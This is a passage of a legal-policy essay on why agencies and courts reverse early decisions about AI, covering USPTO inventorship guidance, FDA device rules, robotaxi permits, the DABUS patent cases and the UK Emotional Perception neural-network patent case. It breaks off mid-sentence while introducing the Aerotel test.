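# Why regulators reverse early decisions on AI: cases from patents, medical devices and autonomous vehicles

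## How agencies decide on AI products and how their decisions are undone

U.S. government agencies decide whether a company may sell an AI product, run it on public roads, or patent an invention that AI helped to make. They mostly apply laws that predate such products, and they have reversed their own positions more than once.

Very different kinds of events lead agencies to reverse their decisions. On October 24, 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits to run driverless taxis in San Francisco. Three weeks earlier, a human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown the victim into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped on top of them, according to Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis*. The department also faulted Cruise for failing to disclose the full details, as KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless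 Taxis in San Francisco* reported.

On November 28, 2025, the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) withdrew "in its entirety" the guidance it had issued 21 months earlier on who counts as the inventor when AI assists. Every court decision cited in USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) dates from 2022 or earlier, so all of them were available when the office wrote the first version. But the administration had changed, and the new one had ordered agencies to review its predecessor's AI policies, as the law firm Jones Day explained in *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025).

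Both are reversals because an authority contradicted its own earlier decision on the same question. How easily an authority can do that depends on the legal form of the first decision, which differs among patents, medical devices and cars.

### Patents

The USPTO examines each application before it grants a patent. The applicant files a description of the invention and a set of claims, and an examiner checks both against the patent statute and allows or rejects the claims. A rejected applicant can appeal to a board inside the office, and from there to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, whose rulings bind the office. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the court held that only a natural person can be an inventor, and the USPTO now instructs examiners to reject any application that lists an AI system as an inventor.

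Such instructions are guidance, meaning published statements of how the agency will apply the law. In its February 2024 guidance, the USPTO told examiners to judge AI-assisted inventions by a test that courts use to decide which of several people are joint inventors. The USPTO replaced that guidance in 2025 and called the use of this test a mistake. It reasoned that an AI system is a tool like laboratory equipment, so one person working with AI raises no question of joint inventorship. Inventorship then depends only on whether that person conceived the invention, which requires a settled idea of the particular solution and not just a research plan.

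A commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, *USPTO Publishes New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, pointed out that none of this changed the case law. Examiners also generally presume that the people named in an application are the true inventors. A mistake about who, or what, made the invention is therefore likely to surface only years later, when someone challenges the patent in court. The judge will then follow the Federal Circuit, whatever the guidance was at the time.

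### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by how much regulation is needed to give reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. Class I devices are subject only to general controls, such as rules on good manufacturing practice. Class II devices must also meet special controls that the agency writes for each type of device. Class III devices, which are high-risk, require premarket approval (FDA, *Regulatory Controls*). The FDA classifies generic types of device rather than single products, and its *Classify Your Medical Device* puts the number of types at about 1,700.

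A new kind of device starts in class III whatever its risk, because the law puts everything there that was not on the market before May 28, 1976. Most makers get their devices out of class III through 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker submits information meant to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, an earlier device that is legally on sale and did not need premarket approval. If no predicate exists, the maker can request a "De Novo" classification, in which the FDA creates a new device type in class I or II. The FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging Software* (2026) explains that the newly classified device can then serve as the predicate for later ones. An early decision about AI software can therefore set the standard against which competitors' products are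 judged.

The FDA can also exempt a class II type from the 510(k) requirement if it finds that clearance is not necessary to assure safety and effectiveness. Since 1998 it has weighed four factors:

- whether the device has a significant history of misleading claims or inherent risks;
- whether the characteristics it needs in order to work safely are well established;
- whether users would readily detect a change that affects safety before it did harm, or, failing that, whether the change would leave the risk materially the same;
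- whether changes to the device would be likely to put it in a different class.

The FDA restated these four factors in *Making Permanent Regulatory Flexibilities Provided During the COVID-19 Public Health Emergency* (2021), a notice withdrawing its parent department's three-month-old proposal to exempt 84 device types from the 510(k) step. The department had relied on a count of adverse-event reports and had considered none of the factors. Even a valid exemption removes only the 510(k) step, and the other controls still apply.

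### Vehicles

For cars, by contrast, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and each maker certifies that its own vehicles meet them. No federal office approves a model before it goes on sale. The law forbids the sale of a vehicle that does not comply, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a notice on certification.

The standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors and seat belts, but not how well software drives. In a July 2026 ruling on a vehicle from the robotaxi company Zoox, NHTSA wrote that "there are no performance requirements" for an automated driving system, as quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). A maker's certification of a driverless car therefore does not cover how well the car drives itself. One former industry executive told Axios that the ruling would help Tesla self-certify its robotaxi. Cathy Chase,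 who heads a road-safety group, objected that there was "no evidence yet" that such vehicles are safe. Alongside the Zoox exemption, NHTSA announced a three-year project to develop the first performance standards, in *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

Until those exist, the agency's main tool for regulating driving software is the defect investigation. It can open one after complaints, crash reports or information from the police. Investigations generally take 4 to 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026). If staff find a safety defect, the maker must recall the vehicles and pay for the remedy, which for software is sometimes an over-the-air update.

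NHTSA also grants exemptions to vehicles that cannot meet a standard. Zoox needed one because its robotaxi has no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. According to Carrier Management (2026), the exemption allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years and requires additional reporting of crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA applied a narrow test, asking, for example, whether the vehicle stops as well as one with a brake pedal.

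States license drivers and write traffic law, while federal law limits their power to set vehicle standards. California requires two permissions for a driverless taxi service, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) explains how two agencies divide the decision in its *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). The Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the vehicles may use public roads, and must be satisfied that they pose no unreasonable risk. The CPUC reviews a passenger safety plan and decides whether the company may carry paying passengers.

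In November 2025, the DMV approved the robotaxi company Waymo's expansion into new areas and its use of a new vehicle. Waymo applied to the commission in January 2026, and commission staff approved the application in August. San Diego's transit agency had protested that stalled cars could block its trolley tracks. Staff replied that the DMV was responsible for safe operation on the road.

These California permits apply only to automated driving, which the law distinguishes from driver assistance. An automated driving system performs the whole driving task with no expectation that a human is paying attention, whereas a human must continuously supervise a driver support feature. NHTSA made this distinction in a proposed rule in the Federal Register. Engineers use a finer scale, set by the standards body SAE International, that runs from Level 0 to Level 5. A car that keeps its lane and its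 distance while the driver watches is at Level 2. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, and the human must take over when those conditions end. Robotaxis are at Level 4 and need no human within their permitted area. A Level 5 car could drive anywhere, but nobody sells one yet.

California's definition of an autonomous vehicle excludes any vehicle that needs a person to monitor it. A service called a robotaxi can therefore fall outside the California Public Utilities Commission's autonomous vehicle program. Pat Tsen, a senior official at the commission, explained on The Rideshare Guy's *The Driverless Digest* why it did not treat Tesla's robotaxi service as an autonomous vehicle service.

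### How firmly each kind of decision holds

The decision to close an investigation is the easiest of these to undo because it gives the manufacturer no rights. NHTSA can open a new investigation of the same vehicles as soon as it has reason to, based on new complaints or crash data, without consulting the public first. Reaching a new conclusion may again take a year or more.

Guidance does not bind the public. The FDA, for example, described its pandemic enforcement policies as "nonbinding views" that left every legal duty in place. But agency staff do follow guidance, so a change matters to applicants. Agencies like guidance because it is quick to issue. NHTSA issued its first automated-vehicle policy in 2016 as guidance rather than a rule "in order to speed the delivery" of a framework. Guidance is just as quick to remove, and the USPTO needed only a two-page notice to replace one version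 with another. Letters that interpret a rule are not much harder to reverse. In 2020 NHTSA abandoned a position on certification that it had taken in a 2016 letter to Google and returned to its older reading.

An individual approval gives its holder something to defend, but how well the holder can defend it depends on the law behind the approval. California's DMV can suspend a driverless permit immediately, and its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) states that "there is no set time for a suspension". The main ground for suspension, "unreasonable risk", is not defined in the state's 2026 regulations, according to the law firm Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). A DMV suspension also automatically suspends the company's authority from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). The existing rules set out no clear process for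 restoring that authority, as Commissioner Matthew Baker observed in the CPUC's proposed *Track 1A Decision* (2026).

Patents are at the other extreme, because the USPTO cannot withdraw one by letter after granting it. Cancelling a patent requires a formal review or a court judgment. Outsiders can also ask a court to overturn an approval, but they may be unlikely to succeed. Opponents of Waymo's permit tried, and the court found that the commission had not abused its discretion, according to Perkins Coie's *CPUC Did Not Abuse its Discretion*.

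Rules, which bind both companies and the agency, are the hardest decisions to undo. To change one, an agency must normally publish a proposal, take comments and issue a final text, and courts can strike down the new rule if the agency doesn't justify it adequately. NHTSA has finished one rule on automated vehicles since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, and has ten more in development. It first asked for comments on a safety framework for automated driving in 2020 and was still analyzing them in mid-2026.

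An agency can approve a product years before it writes the corresponding rule. The FDA classified Caption Health's machine-learning imaging software in February 2023, within five months of the request, but didn't add the new device type to the federal regulations until June 2026. An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency has considered comments. NHTSA announced one in July 2026 to let vehicles built before an exemption was granted benefit from it.

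### Products that change after approval

All these instruments work best on a product that doesn't change after the decision, but AI software often does. A company can update the driving software across its whole fleet, and a safety record from millions of miles on the old version may not apply to the new one.

Regulators have responded by trying to approve changes as well as products. Under California's 2026 rules, a company must obtain a permit modification for any of seven kinds of change, including to the level of automation or the days of operation. For some software, the FDA accepts a predetermined change control plan, which lets it assess modifications before the maker has written them. The maker lists the modifications it intends to make, describes how it will test each one, and keeps users informed as versions change.

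Performance also depends on the data developers used and on where the product runs. An image-reading program may do well on one hospital's scanners and patients and badly on another's. The FDA requires the imaging software it classified in 2023 to be tested on data kept separate from the training data. The test data must include enough cases from each important patient group and each kind of image acquisition to measure performance separately for each.

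The same concern helped defeat a petition to exempt four types of radiology AI from 510(k) review, which the FDA received in October 2025 and refused on April 1, 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey counted at least 255 radiology AI devices that the agency cleared in 2025 alone.

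The petitioner argued that radiologists would readily notice a change that made the software unsafe, which is the third of the FDA's exemption factors. The agency disagreed because a doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct alarm from a false one without a biopsy, so an error can lead to a misdiagnosis before anyone recognizes it. A maker's earlier clearance also proved little about its next product. The FDA had looked at one category of this software over several years and found that it had put every submission on hold, including many from companies that already had a similar device authorized. The reasons included flaws in performance testing or its results.

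Researchers have found that partially automated driving systems have trouble with snow, work zones and worn lane markings. For Level 4 vehicles, industry reviews covering roughly 7 million miles reported 85% fewer injury-causing crashes, but those vehicles drove only in selected areas. The figure may well be right for those areas, but a regulator deciding whether to approve the vehicles in another city must still judge how large a reduction to expect there.

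## What counts as a reversal: patents that name an AI as inventor

A decision is reversed when the same authority, or a higher one, later gives a contradictory answer to the same question. If Australia refuses a patent that South Africa has granted, that is not a reversal, because neither country's patent office ranks above the other and each applies its own statute. Two agencies in one state can also reach different conclusions about the same robotaxi without a reversal if one is judging road safety and the other passenger service.

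Reversals take several forms. A court or appeal board can annul a decision, setting it aside as legally wrong. An agency can rescind, or formally withdraw, its own decision or guidance. It can also suspend a permission, as California's DMV did with Cruise, halting the activity without ruling out its return. And an authority can reinterpret the law, announcing a new reading of a text that hasn't changed. Reinterpretation can overlap with the other three, because it is a reason for the new answer, while they are things an authority does to an earlier decision.

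It is often hard to tell whether two answers concern the same question. Patent applications that name an AI as inventor are a good test, because Stephen Thaler filed corresponding applications in at least eleven jurisdictions. Thaler owns DABUS, an AI system made up of many artificial neural networks, whose name is short for "device for the autonomous bootstrapping of unified sentience". Thaler says that random disturbances to the connections between the networks produce new combinations of concepts, and that the system reinforces the useful ones. One result was a food container with a fractal shape. Thaler named DABUS as its inventor and stated that an AI had generated the invention autonomously.

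### South Africa: a grant after a check of the forms

South Africa's Companies and Intellectual Property Commission accepted Thaler's application on June 24, 2021 and completed the grant by publishing it on July 28. This was the first patent any office had granted with an AI as the named inventor. But the South African office checks only the paperwork, not whether the invention deserves a patent. If the paperwork is in order, the office "pretty much rubber stamps" the application, according to the lawyer Kirk Hartung in IPWatchdog's *DABUS Gets Its First Patent in South Africa Under Formalities Examination* (2021).

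Ryan Abbott, the law professor who led Thaler's team, replied that the office does carry out a formal examination. Thaler had first filed an international application, a single filing that an applicant can then take into many national offices. According to Abbott, the South African office had to rely on the inventor named there, whom the World Intellectual Property Organization had already accepted. Abbott was defending the grant, but his argument makes it a weaker precedent, because if the office had to accept the named inventor, it did not decide whether a machine could be one.

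In a sense, the office still decided the question by granting Thaler a patent, though there are signs that its officials didn't notice they were doing so. Under the South African Patents Act, only the inventor, or someone who acquired the right to apply from the inventor, can apply for a patent. The grant to Thaler was therefore valid only if DABUS was an inventor and Thaler got his right to apply from it.

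Christopher Mhangwane and David Cochrane of the firm Spoor & Fisher examined the documents and concluded that the application should have failed even the check of forms. The standard form includes a phrase stating that the applicant acquired the right to apply by assignment from the inventor. Somebody had deleted it from Thaler's form, and the application contained no other proof of his right. A 2009 directive from the patent office waives proof of assignment in some cases where an applicant comes through the international route. Mhangwane and Cochrane argued that the directive cannot waive proof entirely, because the Act requires some. They also pointed out that the Act refers to the inventor as "him" and as a "person". If they are right about the forms, the office missed a gap in the paperwork it was supposed to check, which makes it even less likely that anyone there considered whether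 a machine can invent.

A patent office can consider whether an AI can be an inventor even while it is only checking forms. The Australian office was also checking forms when it told Thaler's attorneys that he had to name a human, and it went on to issue a reasoned decision. In the UK Court of Appeal, Lord Justice Birss, outvoted by his two colleagues, accepted that a machine could not be an inventor under the British statute. He would still have let the application proceed, because he thought that an applicant need only state whom he genuinely believes to be the inventor and that the office need not test the claim. Under his approach, a grant would have shown only that the applicant had completed the form honestly.

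South Africa's grant is best understood in the same way. If a court there revoked the patent, it would reverse the decision to grant one to Thaler, but not a decision on whether an AI can be an inventor, because the office does not seem to have taken a position on that. Mhangwane and Cochrane, who wrote after November 2022, mentioned no challenge to the patent, and it is not clear whether anyone has brought one since. The grant is of little help in getting patents in other countries. An applicant can often use a foreign application to secure an earlier filing date, but the USPTO refuses this if the foreign application names an AI as the sole inventor.

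### Australia: three answers in fourteen months

Australian officials and judges did address the question, and between February 2021 and April 2022 they answered it three times. The dispute began with a regulation that requires the applicant to "provide the name of the inventor". The Patents Act does not define "inventor", but section 15 lists who may receive a patent:

- a person who is the inventor;
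- a person who would be entitled to have the patent assigned to them;
- a person who derives title to the invention from the inventor, or from someone in the second group;
- the legal representative of any of these who has died.

On February 9, 2021, the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that DABUS could not be an inventor and that the application had lapsed. He thought it "reasonable to argue" that AI systems might be capable of inventing, and said he had no evidence of whether the ordinary meaning of "inventor" now covered them. He objected that section 15 could not work with a machine as inventor, because a machine cannot own property and so has nothing to assign and no title that anyone could derive from it. Thaler had compared himself to the owner of a fruit tree, who owns the fruit. The Deputy Commissioner answered that the tree's owner has the fruit from the start and does not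 receive it *from* the tree, whereas the statute requires title to come from the inventor.

On July 30, 2021, Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set this decision aside in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021). He reasoned that "inventor" is an agent noun, a noun formed from a verb to describe whoever or whatever does the action, and that agent nouns such as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" can describe machines. The Commissioner's lawyers had themselves mentioned that a "computer" was once a person who did calculations. Since the Act did not exclude machines, Beach saw no reason to confine "inventor" to its older use. The courts had already broadened the concept of a patentable invention as technology changed, and he thought it made little sense to keep the concept of an inventor fixed.

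Much of the rest of Beach's reasoning concerned the purpose of the Act. Parliament had recently added a clause stating that the Act aims to promote economic wellbeing through technological innovation and the spread of technology. Under the office's reading, an otherwise patentable invention with no human inventor would be unprotected, and its owner might keep it secret. Beach drew here on an article by Abbott, who led the DABUS team. He also thought the office had confused who can invent with who can own. Only a person can own a patent, but Beach thought Thaler could at least arguably derive title from owning and operating DABUS and possessing its output.

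The Commissioner appealed, and on April 13, 2022 five judges sitting as the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia unanimously restored the refusal in *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022). They began with the list in section 15 rather than with the dictionary. The first group is "a person who is the inventor", and the judges held that everyone else on the list must trace a right back to that person. The second group needs an assignment, which something without a legal identity cannot make. The third group takes title from "the inventor", and the judges doubted that Parliament meant a different kind of inventor there than in the first group.

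The judges also relied on history. The Act still defines an invention by reference to the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, which allowed patents for the "true and first Inventor". For centuries the courts had treated a patent as a reward for human ingenuity, and nothing suggested that Parliament meant the current Act to change this. The Full Court conceded that no earlier case had dealt with an AI, but it criticized Beach for deciding what policy would be desirable and then treating that policy as the purpose of the statute. The judges thought somebody should address "with some urgency" whether the law should recognize AI inventors and who should then own the patents, but they did not think reinterpreting section 15 was the way to do it.

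Beach is right that an English speaker could call a machine an inventor without misusing the word. But the statute uses the word in a scheme for passing on property rights, and his reading requires those rights to begin with something that cannot hold any. The Full Court's reading of section 15 avoids this problem, and it fits the older statutes, which listed the inventor's assignees and legal representatives. Beach has the stronger argument on practical consequences, since under the Full Court's reading a purely machine-made invention could have no possible applicant.

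Both court rulings were reversals, because each time a higher authority contradicted the decision below. Both were annulments and also reinterpretations, since the wording of section 15 did not change. The two courts worked from the same agreed facts about DABUS but read the statute differently. The patent office held to its answer throughout. Someone who compared only the first decision with the last would find no reversal, although for more than eight months the official position in Australia was that an AI could be an inventor.

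A court can uphold an agency's decision and still correct its reasoning. The Deputy Commissioner had assumed that "person" in the first line of section 15 included companies, as it normally does in Australian statutes, but the Full Court held that it means a human being there.

The Federal Court of Australia also left open whether the law might treat Thaler as the inventor because he owned and ran the machine. Nobody had raised the question, because the parties agreed that he was not the inventor, but the court noted that this is a question of law, which parties cannot settle by agreement. The patent office would therefore not be reversing itself if it one day granted a patent on an AI's output with the AI's owner named as inventor. The appeal board of the European Patent Office similarly said, in its July 2022 reasons for rejecting the European DABUS applications, that it knew of no case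 law that would stop the user or owner of such a device from naming himself as inventor.

In November 2022, Australia's High Court refused to hear Thaler's appeal. It called the case "not the appropriate vehicle" for the questions of principle he wanted to raise.

### United States: a new test for people who use AI

In the United States, every authority that ruled on DABUS held that it could not be an inventor. The USPTO refused Thaler's applications in April 2020, a district court upheld the refusal in September 2021, and the Federal Circuit affirmed it in *Thaler v. Vidal* in 2022. The question was easier to decide under the American statute than under the Australian one, because the American statute defines an inventor as "the individual" who invented or discovered the subject matter. The Supreme Court had already held that "individual" in a statute ordinarily means a human being, and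 the Federal Circuit found no sign that Congress had meant anything else.

The court expressly left open whether a human who invents with the help of AI can get a patent. That question matters to many more applicants, and it is the one on which the USPTO has changed its position. The office had been collecting opinions on it since 2019. In 2023 it heard from 32 speakers and received 69 written comments, and the commenters disagreed about what AI systems can do. The American Intellectual Property Law Association thought that humans still made the core inventive decisions. An international federation of patent attorneys thought that AI was becoming able to produce patentable results after a human had merely given it a problem.

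The office set out its first answer in the USPTO's *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab*, a 1998 case about joint inventors. To count as a joint inventor under *Pannu*, a person must meet three conditions:

1. they helped in a significant way to conceive the invention or to reduce it to practice;
2. their part was "not insignificant in quality" next to the invention as a whole;
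3. they did more than teach the real inventors things already well known in the field.

A person who fails any one of these three factors is not an inventor. "Reduction to practice", which means making the invention work, is not enough on its own to make someone an inventor. The USPTO acknowledged that courts generally apply the test to people who invent together, but it reasoned that one person who invents with an AI system must also make a significant contribution, and that the same three factors should be used to judge that contribution.

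In November 2025 the office rejected that step, because a single human who uses AI has no possible joint inventor. The remaining test is conception, which the courts define as the formation in the inventor's mind of a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The person must know every element of the claim clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could make the invention without extensive research or experiment. When several people work together with AI, examiners still apply *Pannu* to decide which of them are inventors.

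The 2025 notice was both a rescission, because the office withdrew its own guidance, and a reinterpretation, because the statute had not changed. The office contradicted itself on which test applies to a person working alone with an AI, but that doesn't yet show that any patent application would have a different outcome now than in 2024.

#### A chemist who accepts the AI's molecule

Suppose a chemist wants a compound that blocks a certain receptor. She types this goal into an AI system that somebody else built, and the system returns a structure that nobody has made before. She sees that it looks promising, makes the compound by standard methods and finds that it works. She then files a patent application for the compound, naming herself as the sole inventor.

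Under the 2024 guidance she would probably fail. Having a goal or a research plan is not conception, and a person who only presents a problem to an AI may not be an inventor of its output. Making the compound is only reduction to practice. On the second factor, the claimed invention is the structure, and the AI supplied all of it. The USPTO also wrote that someone who "merely recognizes and appreciates" an AI's output is not necessarily an inventor, particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to others in the field. An examiner who knew all this should have rejected the claim. Naming someone else as the inventor would not have fixed the problem, because no other human had contributed.

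She could still have argued that the way she constructed a prompt to draw out a particular solution was a significant contribution, or that a successful experiment on the AI's output was one. The guidance allowed for both. The second argument matters in chemistry, because in unpredictable fields courts sometimes hold that nobody has conceived a compound until someone has made it.

Under the 2025 notice, the result depends on what counts as forming an idea. When she typed the request, she had only a research plan, which is not conception under either version. Once she has read the output, she knows the position of every atom and could tell a colleague how to make the compound. If that knowledge is enough, she conceived the compound. The USPTO gave this view some support. It wrote that AI systems may "generate ideas" and still be tools, and it quoted a nineteenth-century Supreme Court decision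 on Samuel Morse's telegraph patent, according to which it makes no difference whether an inventor gets information from books or from talking with experts.

Morse, however, combined what he learned into an invention of his own, whereas the chemist received hers complete. Courts have held that a person who takes an invention from someone else and appreciates its value has not conceived it. The 2024 guidance cited one such case, but the 2025 notice doesn't mention it. It is uncertain whether the rule applies to the chemist, because the idea in the earlier case came from another human inventor, and if an AI is only a tool, hers did not.

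Lawyers disagree about how much the notice changed. Foley Hoag's *USPTO Issues Superseding Guidance On Inventorship For AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) argued that the threshold for inventorship had fallen, so that a researcher who selects one promising compound from an AI's output "could now be considered an inventor". Rich and Borella (2025) found a difference between the old and new guidance only where there is a single human inventor, because significant contribution to conception was already the first *Pannu* factor. They thought the new tone might matter more than the new content. Barnes & Thornburg's *USPTO Resets AI Inventorship Guidance* predicted "modest refinements rather than structural change" for chemical companies that use AI to screen compounds.

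One weakness of Foley Hoag's reading is that it describes the new standard in the language of the old one, as a "significant contribution" to conception. The 2025 notice requires a person working alone to have conceived the whole invention. Taken literally, this is harder to meet, and it could hurt a chemist who designs half of a molecule and lets the AI complete it. Her half could have been enough under the 2024 standard, but now she must also have conceived the AI's half, which is possible only if reading the AI's output counts as conception.

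The USPTO's *Example 2*, a hypothetical from 2024, shows how the office treats ordinary cases. Marisa, a professor, is looking for a prostate cancer drug that binds to a mutated protein. Her colleague Raghu runs about 20,000 compounds from a public dataset through an AI that predicts how strongly each will bind, and Marisa picks the top six. She and Naz, a postdoctoral researcher, find that the best one also binds to the normal protein, which could cause side effects, so they work out how to change its structure to make a new compound. The office concluded that Marisa and Naz were the inventors. Raghu was not, because he had only used ordinary skill to enter the data and sort the results. Neither was Lauren, who had trained and maintained the AI without this problem in mind. Under the 2025 notice, *Pannu* still applies to Marisa and Naz because two people did the inventive work, and nothing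 suggests a different result.

The table compares these cases, with the "reading counts" question left open where it matters.

| What the human did | 2024 guidance | 2025 notice |
|---|---|---|
| Named the AI as inventor | Rejected | Rejected |
| Owned or maintained the AI, nothing more | Not an inventor | Not an inventor |
| Redesigned a compound that the AI had ranked highly | Inventor | Inventor |
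| Working alone, designed a significant part of a molecule and let the AI supply the rest | Inventor | Inventor only if reading the AI's part counts as conceiving it |
| Working alone, accepted the AI's molecule unchanged | Probably not an inventor | Inventor only if reading the structure counts as conceiving it |

Whichever way the courts answer that question, only one of the five outcomes changes. If reading counts, the chemist in the last row goes from probably failing to succeeding. If it doesn't, she fails as before, but the chemist who designed part of the molecule can no longer get a patent that she could have had in 2024. The rescission was formally complete, but it affects a narrow group of people and may not help them.

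That narrow set may be growing, particularly in drug research. *AI Is Inventing Molecules* (2026), by the patent lawyers Goldstein and Holman, collects real cases that resemble the chemist's. In one, researchers used generative models to design new antibiotics. The models produced nearly 30 million candidate structures, and the researchers made and tested 22. One, DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. The researchers had defined the problem and the criteria for judging candidates, but they did not know DN1's structure until the AI generated it. In another, Insilico Medicine used AI to find a target for treating a lung disease and a molecule that inhibits that target. The drug reached Phase II trials about 18 months after the target was identified.

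Goldstein and Holman declined to say who the legal inventors were because they lacked the full facts. They object that the 2025 notice requires a human to have complete conception but leaves open what happens if no human does. The office could grant a patent in that case, and a court could later find it invalid. The owner could not correct the error, because the missing contributor would be an AI, which the law forbids naming as an inventor. They want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply without naming an inventor. Their criticism also applies to the 2024 guidance, which would have denied patents to some of the same inventions. But the 2024 guidance warned applicants about the problem, whereas under the 2025 notice they may not discover it until a competitor sues.

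#### A legal correction or a change of policy

The 2025 notice justifies the rescission only on the legal ground that *Pannu* does not fit a person working alone. The argument is respectable and does not depend on who is president. Even the 2024 guidance stated that *Pannu* generally applies to two or more people, so a careful lawyer could have objected as soon as the office extended it to a person working alone. On this reading, the office corrected a legal mistake.

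The other reading is that the office changed its guidance because of Executive Order 14179, President Trump's January 2025 order that agencies revise his predecessor's AI policies to promote American leadership in AI. Jones Day connected the new guidance to this order and saw signs of a "pro-patent, pro-AI landscape". The USPTO made the same connection in an alert announcing the change, which said that the new guidance "implements Executive Order 14179", although the notice does not mention the order. The way the office made the change also supports this reading. In 2024 it had called its guidance an "iterative process" that it might supplement as AI advanced or as courts ruled, and it had asked the public for comments. In 2025 it withdrew the whole text without citing an advance in AI, a new ruling or any application that examiners had wrongly rejected, and it did not ask for comments.

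An executive order also prompted the first version. In October 2023, President Biden gave the office 120 days to publish guidance on AI and inventorship. Both presidents' orders made the office take up the subject, but neither specified a legal test, as the office quoted and described them, so they explain the timing of the guidance better than its content.

Both readings could be right, since the new administration may have prompted the office to look again and the office may then have found a real mistake. How much weight each deserves depends partly on how the new test treats the chemist. If it favors people who accept an AI's output unchanged, it does what a pro-patent administration would want. If courts require her to have conceived the molecule before she saw it, the office will have made patents harder to get for some people who work alone with AI, which is easier to explain as a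 correction of the law than as a policy of encouraging AI.

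## Fitting a new technology into an old legal category

The Australian courts and the USPTO changed their answers on AI and inventorship without learning anything new about AI. Many reversals of this kind can be explained by how legal categories are written. Legislators write a category such as "program" or "driver" with the things of their own day in mind, and a new technology may have only some of the features they were thinking of. The text doesn't settle which features matter, so an official has to choose, and the next official with authority over the question may choose differently.

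If this explanation is right, the facts should stay the same from one ruling to the next, and officials should disagree only about the category. The rulings should also stop changing once the highest court has defined the category. A British patent application for a music recommender is a good test because officials and courts ruled on it five times between 2022 and 2026.

### The music recommender

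The patent application dates from April 2019 and now belongs to a company called Emotional Perception AI (Leeming, *Emotional Perception*, 2026). The company's system recommends media files, such as music tracks, that should give the user a similar emotional response to one the user already likes. It uses an artificial neural network, which passes numbers through successive layers of simple calculations. Each layer applies adjustable weights and biases to the numbers it receives. Training adjusts these weights and biases until the network's outputs come close to a set of targets.

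The developers train this network on descriptions of how people perceive each track and on measurable properties such as tone, timbre, speed and loudness. They use the descriptions to calculate how far apart two tracks are in meaning. The network calculates its own distance from the measurable properties alone. If people describe a piano piece and a folk song in much the same words, the distance in meaning might be only 0.2, while the untrained network puts the tracks 0.9 apart. Training changes the network's weights until its distances for this pair and many others are close to the distances in meaning. The network can then place a new track by its sound, and the system can find tracks in a database that should feel similar, whatever their genre.

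The applicant said that comparing pairs of tracks in this way during training was new and inventive, but did not say it had invented a new type of network.

Section 1(2) of the UK Patents Act 1977 excludes several things from counting as inventions, including "a program for a computer", but only "as such". The wording comes from Article 52 of the 1973 European Patent Convention. Programmers at that time wrote out their instructions, but a neural network gets its weights through training. The table shows how each ruling dealt with this difference.

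| Date | Who decided | Is a neural network a program? | Result for the recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 22, 2022 | Patent office hearing officer | Yes | Refused |
| November 21, 2023 | High Court | No | Not excluded |
| July 19, 2024 | Court of Appeal | Yes | Excluded |
| February 11, 2026 | Supreme Court | Yes | Not excluded, sent back to the office |
| Reported October 2, 2026 | A different hearing officer | Already settled | Refused |

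### Whether a network is a program

Phil Thorpe, a hearing officer at the UK Intellectual Property Office (UKIPO), made the 2022 decision. According to the patent firm Keltie, he thought that a network on its own was "no more than an abstract mathematical algorithm". He thought that using it in a recommendation engine was enough to avoid the exclusion for mathematical methods, but not the exclusion for programs.

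Sir Anthony Mann heard the appeal in the High Court, where the lawyers told him that no earlier case had dealt with the question. He first considered a network built as a physical box of electronics and found no program in it. Most networks are instead imitations of such a box, produced by software on a conventional computer. Mann reasoned that the imitation works in substance as the box does, so if the box isn't running a program, the imitation isn't one either.

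Lord Justice Birss, who had dissented in the British DABUS case, wrote the Court of Appeal's judgment. He defined a computer as a machine that processes information, and a program as a set of instructions for a computer to do something. He concluded that the weights and biases are a program, whether they are in software or in circuits, because they make the machine process information in a particular way.

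Mann and Birss agreed that a hardware neural network and its software emulation must have the same legal status. Mann decided that the hardware version had no program and applied the same conclusion to the software, but Birss decided that the weights were instructions in either form, so the hardware version had a program too.

The UK Supreme Court agreed with Birss on this point, though it thought his definition of a computer was too broad because it would include a basic oven, a smoke detector and an old-fashioned jukebox. The court considered a computer to be a machine that performs computations, and a program to be a set of instructions that any kind of computer can follow to manipulate data. According to its summary of the judgment, *Emotional Perception AI Limited (Appellant) v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026), people can implement a network on many types of hardware, so the network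 is not itself a type of hardware. The court also thought it irrelevant that a training process, rather than a person, had produced the instructions.

This is more convincing than Mann's reasoning, which depends on the box containing no program. If a manufacturer permanently built a payroll program into a chip, most people would still call it a program, and fixed weights serve the same function in a network.

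Of the four rulings on whether a network is a program, only the High Court's differed. The poor fit between networks and the word "program" explains why the High Court departed from the patent office's answer and why the Court of Appeal returned to it. It can't explain why the Supreme Court then reversed the Court of Appeal, because those two courts agreed on that question.

### The recommender under the Aerotel test

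Under the Patents Act, a program is excluded only "as such", so an invention can use a program and still qualify. From 2006, British courts and the UKIPO decided which inventions qualified by using a test from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Aerotel v Telco*. It has four steps:

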